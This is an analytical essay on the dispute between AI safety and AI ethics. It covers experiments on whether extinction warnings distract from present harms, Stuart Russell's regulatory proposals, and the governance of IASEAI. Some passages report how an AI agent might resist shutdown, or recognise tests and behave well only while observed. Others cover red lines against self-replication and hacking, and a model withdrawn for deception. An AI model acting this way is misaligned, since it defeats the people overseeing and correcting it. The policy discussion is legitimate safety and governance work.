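| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
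| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms would have fallen. Only one did, the impact rating in Study 2, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The drop did not recur in Study 3, which deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, whereas participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome.

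Study 3 did not find an effect, which does not prove there is none, but its results limit how large a drop there could be. The unadjusted p-value for the impact rating was 0.45, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. A drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with that interval.

Even participants who had read about existential threats rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

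The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes individuals dismiss bias or misinformation, but they show little about what editors choose to cover. A participant can rate both kinds of harm a ten, while editors have to divide limited space between them. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of coverage. Hoes was careful to tell the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

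Other research suggests that campaigners had a reason to talk about present harms whether or not they wanted AI ethics researchers as allies. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work at the Seismic Foundation and two other organizations, argued that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaign that followed this advice would sound more like AI ethics researchers even if it had formed no coalition with them.

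### Lawmakers, money and companies

There is much less evidence on the other versions. Swoboda and colleagues list politicians who kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI addressed bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Within six months of the "Stochastic Parrots" statement, lawmakers also took up one of its concerns. In September 2023 Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led a letter to nine AI companies about underpaid and overworked data workers (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies*, 2023). DAIR, whose research the letter cited, welcomed it (Kauffman and Hanna, *Turkopticon and The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute Applaud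 Congressional Letter*).

These examples show only that lawmakers did not abandon present harms. Nobody knows how many more rules they would have passed if they had never debated catastrophe, and California's legislators spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. Some lawmakers shared the critics' worry. A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee also said it could not rule out catastrophic risks.

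Money and researchers' time are limited, so AI safety could have drawn them away from AI ethics, but the evidence cited on each side doesn't settle whether it did. Gebru told The Markup that researchers who uncover harms are "extremely under-resourced", which is a reason to fund them but doesn't show that AI safety took their money. Swoboda and colleagues reply that AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding, but those organizations might have received more without AI safety. The answer depends on what funders would otherwise have done. Without CHAI, for example, Open Philanthropy might have spent its grant on preventing pandemics rather than on AI ethics.

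*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the Hoes and Gilardi result as evidence against distraction among individuals, but does not settle the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

Critics' most prominent claim is now that talk of apocalypse distracts from the damage AI companies are already doing, a theory the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* reported in 2026. Bender told the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and hide environmental destruction and exploited labor, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Technology leaders answered that they were warning about an inevitable future and that safety was a top priority.

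These objections have reasonable replies. Most signatories of the extinction statement were academics who did not work for industry, as its organizers wrote in TIME. Swoboda and colleagues think that scaring people would be risky for a company because it invites regulation. They also doubt that fear drove the investment boom. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

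The extinction statement required nothing of the company heads who signed it, which is consistent with both sincere worry and the critics' view that such warnings are marketing. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed such announcements as a way to "manufacture public trust". If a warning counts as marketing both when a company asks for nothing and when it asks for the option of a pause, no warning could count against the critics' view. Companies' lobbying on specific proposed rules would be better evidence.

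### Are AI ethics proposals too vague to build?

Some people in AI safety have the opposite complaint. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a tendency to dismiss AI ethics as "non-technical" and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. A more useful version of the complaint is that ethical demands are hard to turn into requirements an engineer can build to and test.

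Fairness is a good example. Suppose a lender uses a model to flag applicants who are likely to default. Of 100 applicants in each of two groups, 50 would default in the first and 20 in the second. The model catches 80 percent of future defaulters in both groups and wrongly flags 20 percent of everyone else, so its error rates are equal. It flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of whom would default, and 32 in the second, 16 of whom would. A flag is therefore right 80 percent of the time in the first group but only 50 percent in the second, which seems unfair to the second group. An engineer told to make the model fair would still have to choose whether to equalize the error rates or how often flags are right.

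That choice is about values, and many ethics researchers would say that engineers should not make it alone. Other demands from AI ethics are concrete. For example, an inspector can check whether a company has disclosed its training data, as Gebru and her co-authors wanted. Provably beneficial AI is arguably harder to check, because its theorems assume a machine whose payoff is a person's welfare, and no one knows how to verify that about a commercial product.

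### Critics and bridge-builders up to 2026

Bender's position has barely changed. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which Bender wrote with Alex Hanna of DAIR in 2023, contrasted research on real harms with "glorified press releases about existential risks". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender goes further and denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. On this view, AI safety has a deeper problem than its priorities because it lacks a well-defined subject, which leaves very little to cooperate on.

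AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, which weakens the charge that FLI was worrying about imaginary machines. The objections about labor, data and concentrated power apply however capable the systems are, and they remain central to AI ethics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's annual report for 2026, with 91 contributors, examines who holds power over AI, where governance falls short, and how communities try to influence decisions that affect them, according to AIhub's *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026).

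Other critics reject the message of AI safety but could support some of the same policies. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and colleagues give top priority to preventing the suffering that existing and near-term technology can cause. They argue that work on these harms would also reduce existential risk, so that risk need not be made a global priority. Someone with this view might accept rules on autonomous weapons and still refuse to sign the extinction statement.

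Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make the fullest case for cooperation between the two fields. They compared 1,770 papers from AI ethics with 1,780 from AI safety and found that researchers in both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They argue that working together on shared problems would avoid duplicated effort and give policymakers a more complete picture. They recommend "critical bridging", in which the two sides state their disagreements openly and still look for joint work, and they mention IASEAI as an effort already under way.

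Their reasons may differ from those of the ethics researchers who took posts in IASEAI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analyzed titles and abstracts, and left the study of relations between the two communities to sociologists and anthropologists, so there is little systematic evidence about why particular people joined or stayed away. Some, including Marc Rotenberg and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, needed no persuading because they had already signed the pause letter in 2023.

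Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe hollow cooperation, in which researchers from both fields share conferences but talk past each other, and can use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities. The longer lists of harms in the open letters of 2025 could reflect either hollow or substantive cooperation. To tell which, one has to look at what the proponents asked lawmakers to do and what they later researched.

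## Testimony and policy proposals since 2023

On 25 July 2023, four months after the pause letter, Russell testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee about how to regulate AI. Testimony is better evidence of someone's views than a signature on a letter, because the witness chooses the words and has to give reasons. But the committee chooses the subject, and a witness who wants new laws will focus on what legislators can do. Russell's testimony and interviews are also better evidence of his own views than of the other proponents' views.

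### What Russell asked the Senate for

Russell made about a dozen requests in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. The last column of the table shows how closely each relates to provably beneficial AI.

| Request | Reason he gave | Link to the research program |
|---|---|---|
| License AI providers; register hardware, software and perhaps large training runs | Other regulation depends on it, and even restaurants need about ten permits | None |
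| Give researchers access to platforms' systems and data | Recommender algorithms may manipulate users, and outsiders can't test this | Partial: his group had modeled how these algorithms change preferences |
| Define fairness and representative data precisely | Vague definitions slow the adoption of standards | None |
| Label machine-made content and record where human-made content comes from | Disinformation and deepfakes; too many competing standards | None |
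| Guarantee a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine | Little stated; he paired it with measures against impersonation | None |
| Ban algorithms that can decide to kill | The danger extends to civilian life, for example armed security cameras | None: it continues his campaign against autonomous weapons |
| Take systems off the market if they copy themselves, break into computers, defame people or help make bioweapons | Companies had only promised to pay attention to such behavior | Indirect: developers would have to study control |
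| Require a way to shut down a system and all its copies | Some behavior, such as self-replication, calls for immediate termination | Partial: related to the off-switch problem |
| Create a federal AI agency | The technology changes faster than Congress can legislate | None |
| Create an international coordinating body | Every state wants AI to stay under human control | None |
| Pay for safety research | Foundations and private donors funded most of it | Direct: his list includes assistance games |
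| Mandate provably safe and beneficial AI once it exists, with hardware that checks proofs | Until then, only regulation and a culture of safety can prevent serious harm | Direct |

Most of the list can be understood without knowing what an assistance game is. The testimony also counts against the idea that the alliance with AI ethics researchers broadened Russell's message. Sixteen months before IASEAI was incorporated, his written testimony already put bias first among the risks of existing systems, followed by manipulation, disinformation and unemployment. He took the shutdown requirement from guidelines that Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy had developed in 2018.

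His emphasis was different when he spoke. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he mentions bias, disinformation, manipulation and jobs in one sentence and offers to discuss them, then turns to the problem of keeping power over machines more capable than people.

Russell told the senators in a footnote that assistance games were "far from sufficiently well developed" to be a template for deployed systems, so he did not ask Congress to require them. He also admitted that nobody could write a rule prohibiting only those systems that threaten human existence. Instead, he listed things that no system should do.

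In December 2023 Russell gave a Senate forum a shorter statement on one principle: developers should have to show regulators rigorously that a system is safe before releasing it. He had mentioned this principle in July, but the specific rule he proposed then was to withdraw a system once it misbehaved. Now he wanted proof beforehand that a system would not replicate itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. He called these limits "red lines" three months before the scientists' meeting in Beijing.

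He wanted the same rule for open-source systems, which anyone can download and change. Every copy would have to register itself and include code that lets a regulator terminate it. But he warned in the same statement that users can easily strip the safeguards from open-source models, and someone who can do that can presumably remove the termination code too. This difficulty helps explain his interest in hardware.

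*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, went further. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Russell, considered agents that learn by reinforcement and plan over long periods. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind may collect more reward if it stops people from interfering, which is the off-switch problem. Testing may not reveal this, because the agent could recognize a test and behave well until it ended. A test that gave the agent a real chance to escape control would also be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should forbid developers to build such agents beyond a certain level of capability and should control the resources needed to build them. This proposal draws on the research program much more than the July list does, because it depends on what a machine with a fixed objective has reason to do.

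### How a behavioral red line would work

Before releasing a system, a developer would have to provide proof of compliance with behavioral red lines, meaning evidence that the system will not cross them. For self-replication, for example, a regulator would first define the term, perhaps as a system copying itself to a computer where nobody has authorized it to run. Since no evidence is perfect, the regulator would then set the highest acceptable chance of a violation. The developer could release the system only after the regulator had accepted its evidence. If the system copied itself anyway, the regulator would order it off the market and might fine the developer.

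In a January 2026 IASEAI webinar, Russell discussed how the tolerance would depend on the harm, according to an unofficial summary, Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). He thought people might accept a system impersonating a human once a month, but that the limit for extinction should be far stricter.

Russell lists behaviors because "safe" is too vague to enforce. He also acknowledged this problem in an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026). He said that AI companies must prove their systems are safe and benefit people, but that "safe" is hard to define for AI and fairly easy to define for an airplane.

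Some red lines are also much easier to define than others. Self-replication is an event on a computer, and an engineer might prevent it by confining the system to machines that block attempts to copy it. The proof would then be about the confinement, so nobody would have to understand the model. Defamation is harder to define because it depends on whether a statement about a person is false, and no one has a formal definition of truth that covers everything a chatbot might say.

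Russell calls the requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety. For example, a recommender algorithm that gradually makes its users more extreme, his favorite example of a misspecified objective, crosses none of the lines he listed in December 2023. He also expects the rules to bring provably beneficial AI closer, because developers who had to prove compliance would have to learn to predict and control their systems.

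### From a theorem to a duty

Researchers in the program hoped to prove that AI systems would be beneficial. Russell's policy proposals make proof a duty that developers owe the public. He linked the research goal to this duty in July 2023, when he told the senators that researchers would eventually develop provably safe and beneficial AI, "which can then be mandated".

By December he wanted a narrower duty, covering only a few forbidden behaviors, to take effect immediately. His position in the Handelsblatt interview is closer to the original aim, because there he wanted companies to prove both safety and benefit.

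At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell distinguished the technical challenge of building AI systems that operate safely and ethically from the governance challenge of ensuring that only those systems get built. The transcript appears in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

Governments could take on the governance challenge even if the technical one remained unsolved. In the July testimony, Russell wrote that providers must show that their systems meet the safety criteria, and that if they can't, "so be it". Such a requirement has an effect even if nobody can meet it, because it keeps the product off the market. Applied strictly, it would amount to an indefinite pause for every system that could not pass. Russell could therefore ask for it before his own research succeeded.

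### Nobody can yet prove this about large language models

The obvious objection is that no developer could comply. A large language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody understands how they produce its behavior well enough to prove much about it. According to Stellar Moments, Russell said companies argue that governments may not impose any requirement on risk because the companies don't know how to meet one.

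Russell accepted the argument's premise but not its conclusion. He replied that it "wouldn't go down too well" for nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or airplanes. He also imagined an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aircraft. When the regulator asks for safety standards, the companies say that the birds keep eating the passengers and that they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work.

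I think the analogy works well as an argument about who should bear the burden.

The comparison with drug regulation is weaker as an argument for requiring proof. Regulators approve medicines based on trial results rather than a mathematical proof of safety. They accept known side effects and sometimes don't know how a medicine works. An AI company could say that extensive testing of a language model is its equivalent of a trial.

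Russell's best answer is that malicious users look for unusual inputs that make AI systems misbehave, so good average performance is not very reassuring. In his July testimony, he gave an example from his own research group, in which an average player used a legal but unusual style of play to beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. Ordinary games had not exposed this weakness.

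Taking Russell's demand literally would still be very disruptive. Hundreds of millions of people already use language models, and a regulator that insisted on proof would have to withdraw them or make exceptions. Russell seems willing to accept much of this disruption. At the webinar he suggested that training a giant black box may not be a feasible way to build AI, because it can't support the guarantees people need.

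### A limit of one in 100 million

According to an unofficial summary from Stellar Moments, Russell proposed limiting the risk of human extinction to perhaps one in 100 million a year, and contrasted that with a 20 percent chance. The summary may not give the exact limit he proposed, but a slightly different figure would barely change the comparison.

If the 20 percent risk is spread evenly over 20 years, with a risk of *r* each year, the chance of surviving all 20 years is (1 − *r*)²⁰ = 0.8. That makes *r* about 1.1 percent, or 1.1 million times the limit. If the limit were a thousand times looser, the risk would still be about 1,100 times the limit.

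The 20 percent figure is a judgment that nobody can check against past cases, and many people would choose a lower number. The table shows how much difference a lower number makes.

| Chance of extinction over 20 years | Chance per year | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% | 1,100,000 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 500 |

The risk over 20 years would have to be no more than about one in 5 million to meet the limit. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely could still conclude that AI development fails Russell's test.

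The limit seems less extravagant when expressed in lives. With eight billion people alive, a one in 100 million annual chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year. A 1.1 percent chance amounts to about 89 million.

A developer could not demonstrate such a low risk just by watching a system. To be 95 percent confident that an event happens less than once in 100 million years, one needs about 300 million years of observation without it. Engineers instead analyze a system's parts. If two safeguards each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. Engineers must know what the parts are and have good reason to think that one failure doesn't make the other more likely. Language models can't be divided into parts that engineers can analyze this way. One line of research that Russell asked the Senate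 to support would build AI from well-defined components, so that engineers could derive the whole system's properties from them.

### Hardware that checks proofs

None of these rules would stop someone who ignores the regulator. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost and publish it anonymously, and Russell told the Senate that policing its spread seemed essentially impossible. Advanced chips are a better target for regulation, because only a few companies make them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

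Russell wants computers to run only programs known to be safe, whereas today's computers run any program that hasn't been identified as malicious. At first, the hardware might only check for a digital signature from an authorized producer, much as web browsers do. Later, each program would come with a proof of its safety, which the hardware would check before running it.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. For example, a program may be required never to write outside its own part of the memory. The programmer attaches a proof that it never does, and the computer checks each step of the proof against the program. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is quick, and whoever runs the program doesn't have to trust the programmer. The approach grew out of the study of formally correct software and owes little to assistance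 games.

By the time of the webinar, Russell had consulted hardware architects, cybersecurity experts and others, and reported that they were "reasonably optimistic". He also argued that checking proofs needs no central authority, which would avoid concentrating power. That seems only partly right, because although the hardware can check a proof without such an authority, somebody must first decide which properties of a program have to be proved.

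Writing those properties down is probably the hardest part, because "does not help anyone make a bioweapon" lacks the precision of a rule about memory. A language model's behavior also depends mostly on its numerical parameters, so a proof about the program that runs the model would reveal little unless it covered the parameters too. Another difficulty is that existing computers would keep working. Russell called the switch to new machines a "huge lift" and suggested that software vendors could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on those machines.

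### Liability

Russell's 2023 requests included fines and recalls, but he did not give liability its own heading. By January 2026, liability had become one of his main proposals. Stellar Moments reports that he complained about software licenses that disclaim nearly all responsibility, citing a Microsoft license that limits the company's liability to $5. He favored strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody can show that the company was careless.

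He expects insurers to supply much of the pressure on companies to show that their systems are safe. A company that may have to pay for harm will want insurance, and an insurer will want evidence of safety before selling it. His precedent is early domestic electricity, which caused so many fires and electrocutions that insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify products.

His other example is the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. He says the company lost about $80 billion after rushing the aircraft to market, and that the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation. The case supports his view that weak regulation can be expensive for an industry. But it complicates his other proposal, because the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft, and certification protects people only if the regulator can check what the manufacturer tells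 it.

Legal liability is better suited to present harms than to extinction. A family can sue over a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, but nobody would be left to sue after extinction, and a company could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. AI ethics researchers have long wanted companies to answer for what their products do, so liability is a natural demand for a coalition that includes them. But the pause letter had already included it in March 2023, and Bengio asked for it at the July hearing.

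### The courtroom and the October 2026 interview

Russell also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. He took the stand on 4 May 2026 as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour and that the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers.

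Russell described the winner-take-all race between companies as a threat to humanity. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that he also listed racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis. He was a paid witness answering questions from one side's lawyers, so the testimony is weak evidence of his priorities, but it does show that he would raise present harms even in a case about control of a leading AI company. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026), but it was not deciding whether Russell was right about AI.

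In October 2026 Russell gave an interview to the technology news site The Information. Its headline, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, sounds like a retreat. Russell said "I think it's about time" about OpenAI's recent decision to scrap a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

In InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, Russell said that he had first used the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014 and now regretted it. He said it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. His terminology has changed more than his views, since the machine in an assistance game was always meant to be uncertain about what people want.

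Russell's policy advice had changed more. In 2023 he had defended a pause because it would give regulation time to catch up. Now he criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development and called instead for mandatory state certification of models before release, as for passenger aircraft. Certification would keep an unsafe model off the market no matter how slowly its developer had built it.

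### What governments had done by December 2026

Russell was not hopeful about governments. At the January webinar he said that AI safety had support from both American parties until the 2024 election, after which venture capitalists helped turn the Republican Party toward deregulation. Later in 2026 he wrote an article for The Guardian under a headline about whether it will take a Chernobyl-scale disaster to bring about regulation. AInauten's summary, *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?*, includes his account of how the White House placed export controls on two Anthropic models, which the company then took offline. The government interrupted access to the models through trade rules rather than safety certification.

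International action consisted mostly of promises. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" but setting no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

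| Demand | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Right to know whether one is dealing with a machine | The EU's AI Act requires disclosure unless it is obvious, with August 2026 as the starting date. A California law of 2025 (SB 243) requires it of companion chatbots that could mislead users |
| Shutdown mechanism | California's SB 1047, which Russell supported, would have required one for the largest models. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
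| Proof of compliance before release | Russell was still asking for certification in October 2026. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to prove anything |
| No AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision |
| Liability | An EU directive of 2024 extends strict product liability to software, for products sold from 9 December 2026 |
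| Hardware that checks proofs | Still a proposal at the January 2026 webinar |
| International coordinating body | The Paris Call and Guterres's request, neither of which creates one |

It is hard to say how much of this Russell and the other proponents caused. Even the EU's disclosure duty, which looks like his clearest success, dates back to the European Commission's draft of April 2021, more than two years before his Senate testimony. California had passed a narrower law in 2018 against bots that deceive people to sell things or influence votes. Russell may still have contributed, since he told the Senate that he had given extensive analysis to the AI Act's early drafting team. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, credited Russell's work with helping to shape the Act, although chairs often praise the witnesses they introduce.

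If Congress had passed a law along the lines discussed at the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal and all three witnesses could also have claimed credit for it. Before any witness spoke, Blumenthal called for a new agency, licensing, independent testing and labels on AI content. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then asked for rigorous safety tests before release, comparing AI models to cars and airplanes, and Bengio asked for licenses and audits. Russell spoke last and said he supported the ideas the committee had been discussing.

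Much of Russell's advice also left little public record. In 2023 he took part in regulatory work at the OECD, the World Economic Forum, UNESCO, the Global Partnership on AI and the European Union. Drafts with his comments, or officials' accounts of whose advice they followed, would be better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a demand and a law. Without such records, one could look for ideas that few other people were promoting. Two such ideas, hardware that checks safety proofs and a numerical limit on the risk of extinction, would be fairly easy to trace to him, but none of the laws and declarations in the table contains either.

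## The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and its demands

Russell spoke at the Senate on his own behalf in 2023. Since 2024 he has also led the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), where several AI ethics researchers hold posts. If working with them changed the proponents' message, the association's demands should differ from Russell's earlier demands and be closer to what AI ethics researchers had been asking for.

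### From scientists to civil society

After the pause letter, Russell helped build a coalition of scientists. In October 2023 he convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). CHAI was a partner. The conveners hoped to reach a shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI and to inform talks between governments. The red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing five months later came out of the same series of meetings. All four conveners later took part in IASEAI.

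CDAC Network, a humanitarian alliance affiliated with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), traces the association's origin to the AI Safety Summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Progress toward cooperation then stalled, and in May 2024 a steering committee under Russell set out to create a "global civil-society voice" for safe and ethical AI. The committee included Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental costs; Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led work on AI rights at the White House; and Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM. IASEAI became a nonprofit corporation in November 2024. It held its first two conferences in Paris, at the OECD's headquarters in February 2025 and at UNESCO's a year later.

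The alliance can't explain demands that Russell made in 2023, because the committee didn't start work until May 2024. Russell knew some of its members long before then, and Rossi had signed FLI's letter on beneficial AI in 2015, but he did not yet have to agree on a program with ethics researchers.

### Who decides

| Post | Holders | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| President pro tempore | Stuart Russell | Leading the association and speaking for it |
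| Interim executive director | Mark Nitzberg | Running the organization |
| Council member | Helen McElhinney of CDAC Network, among others | Developing policies and guiding strategy |
| Member of the Community Committee | McElhinney, Margaret Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni, Rossi, Gaia Marcus and Tara Steele, among others | Building up the association's community |
| Member of the 2024 steering committee | Russell, Crawford, Nelson and Rossi, among others | Preparing the founding |
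| Keynote speaker in 2025 | Ten people, including Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Crawford and Mitchell | Giving a talk |

The officers and the Council make the decisions, and giving a keynote speech does not entitle someone to a vote. The steering committee is harder to classify, because its members could be doing anything from drafting the program to lending a well-known name.

Both of IASEAI's top posts belong to people from CHAI, which Russell founded and Nitzberg directs. Their titles include "pro tempore", meaning the appointments are provisional. In a speech that Digital Watch transcribed in February 2026, Russell called IASEAI a "global, democratic, scientific and professional society". It may not be fully democratic yet, since at least one Council member, McElhinney, was appointed.

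Mitchell, Luccioni and Rossi are the AI ethics researchers closest to the association's decisions. CDAC Network describes them as McElhinney's fellow members, and the Council chose the association's priorities for 2026, so they probably had some say in them. But their own committee deals with community, and its goal for 2026 is to increase membership and participation. Their posts are more than honorary, but not closely involved in drafting policy.

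Mitchell's involvement is the most surprising because she co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" statement against the pause letter. She now helps build an association that FLI funds and one of the letter's signatories leads. Some people on opposite sides of the 2023 dispute have therefore been able to work together, although Emily Bender, who co-wrote the statement, still rejects the whole idea of AI safety.

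### How large the association is

Figures for the association's size differ, partly because people were counting different things. CDAC Network gives "more than 2,000 members", while Russell spoke of "several thousand" in February 2026. Both can be right if membership was between two and three thousand or had grown in the meantime.

The figures for affiliates, which are organizations rather than people, are less consistent. Stellar Moments gives 136 affiliates from more than 100 countries on 29 January 2026. Three weeks later Russell said the number was approaching 200. Unless dozens of organizations joined in those weeks, one of the two figures probably includes applications or is rounded up generously. The figure of more than 100 countries more likely refers to individual members, since otherwise almost every affiliate would have to come from a different country.

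Four days before the second conference opened, Russell reported over 1,300 registrations. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* puts attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. The remaining 500 or so may have been policymakers, campaigners and people who registered but didn't attend. CDAC Network's claim that the first conference drew "thousands of participants" seems too high for an in-person meeting, but it may include people who watched the livestream.

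IASEAI's membership figures are weak evidence that its members support particular demands. When Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI announced its affiliation, it praised IASEAI's research and dialogue on safe and ethical AI but endorsed no policy. Affiliates can also freely drop out of campaigns they dislike.

### Who pays

The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1,850,000 for general support, which the association can spend as it likes. The grant is dated 1 February 2025, five days before the association's first conference. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) lists another $1,950,000, dated 17 July 2026. If the first grant had to last until the second, it provided about $106,000 a month.

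According to Stellar Moments, IASEAI accepts no corporate gifts and runs entirely on volunteers. Given that much money for general support, the claim about volunteers probably describes the Council and its committees rather than everyone who organizes conferences and keeps the accounts. The refusal of corporate gifts is more important because it removes an obvious reason to go easy on AI companies and separates IASEAI from the company heads who signed the extinction statement.

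Refusing corporate money does not make the association independent of FLI. FLI has its own policy program, and its president, Max Tegmark, gave a keynote on red lines at the association's first conference. Without the association's accounts, we can't tell what share of its income comes from FLI, but replacing the $1.9 million without corporate money would be hard. An organization in that position may avoid contradicting its funder without being asked.

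So far there is little sign that FLI dictates IASEAI's agenda. The association's priorities for 2026 do not include the prohibition on superintelligence that FLI had proposed three months earlier, a proposal Russell had signed. The association is also not among the displayed endorsers of FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration. These omissions would be surprising if FLI controlled IASEAI's public positions, but they do not rule out subtler influence, such as FLI choosing to fund people who already agreed with it.

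Companies could also have influence without giving gifts, through the people they employ. Rossi works for IBM, and Mitchell and Luccioni work for Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. In 2023 Russell wanted every copy of an open-source system to register itself and carry code that would let a regulator shut it down, which would be awkward for Hugging Face. The 2026 priorities contain no such rule. That may be a coincidence, since Mitchell and Luccioni are independent-minded critics of the industry and the Council had many reasons to leave out an unpopular technical proposal. A conflict-of-interest policy would still usefully supplement the ban on corporate gifts.

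### The first conference and its call to action

The first conference included talks from both fields. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and conflict, lists talks by Bengio on autonomous agents, Anca Dragan on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Tegmark on existential control. Crawford spoke about sustainability, the journalist Maria Ressa about the media, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz about economic risk.

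An attendee's account, SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), describes safety and governance as dominating the conference, with AI's environmental impact less prominent. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) similarly describes the conference as mainly bringing together people already committed to AI safety. The Center, an advocacy group, thought that discussions would have to include people skeptical of regulation.

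Speakers from the two fields reached a similar conclusion on at least one question. Mitchell told the conference that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed". Ten months earlier, Russell and his co-authors had argued in *Science* that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents that learn by reinforcement and plan over long periods. Both rules would apply to a very capable autonomous agent, though Mitchell's covers any agent that acts without human control, even a weak one, while Russell's is aimed at strong agents that have reason to resist control.

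Russell's criticism of the standard model is that machines are given misspecified objectives. Stiglitz made a similar criticism of the companies that build them. He argued that a firm pursuing its own interest often doesn't serve society, and that regulation would always correct this imperfectly. Many AI ethics researchers find Stiglitz's version easier to accept because it blames people and institutions.

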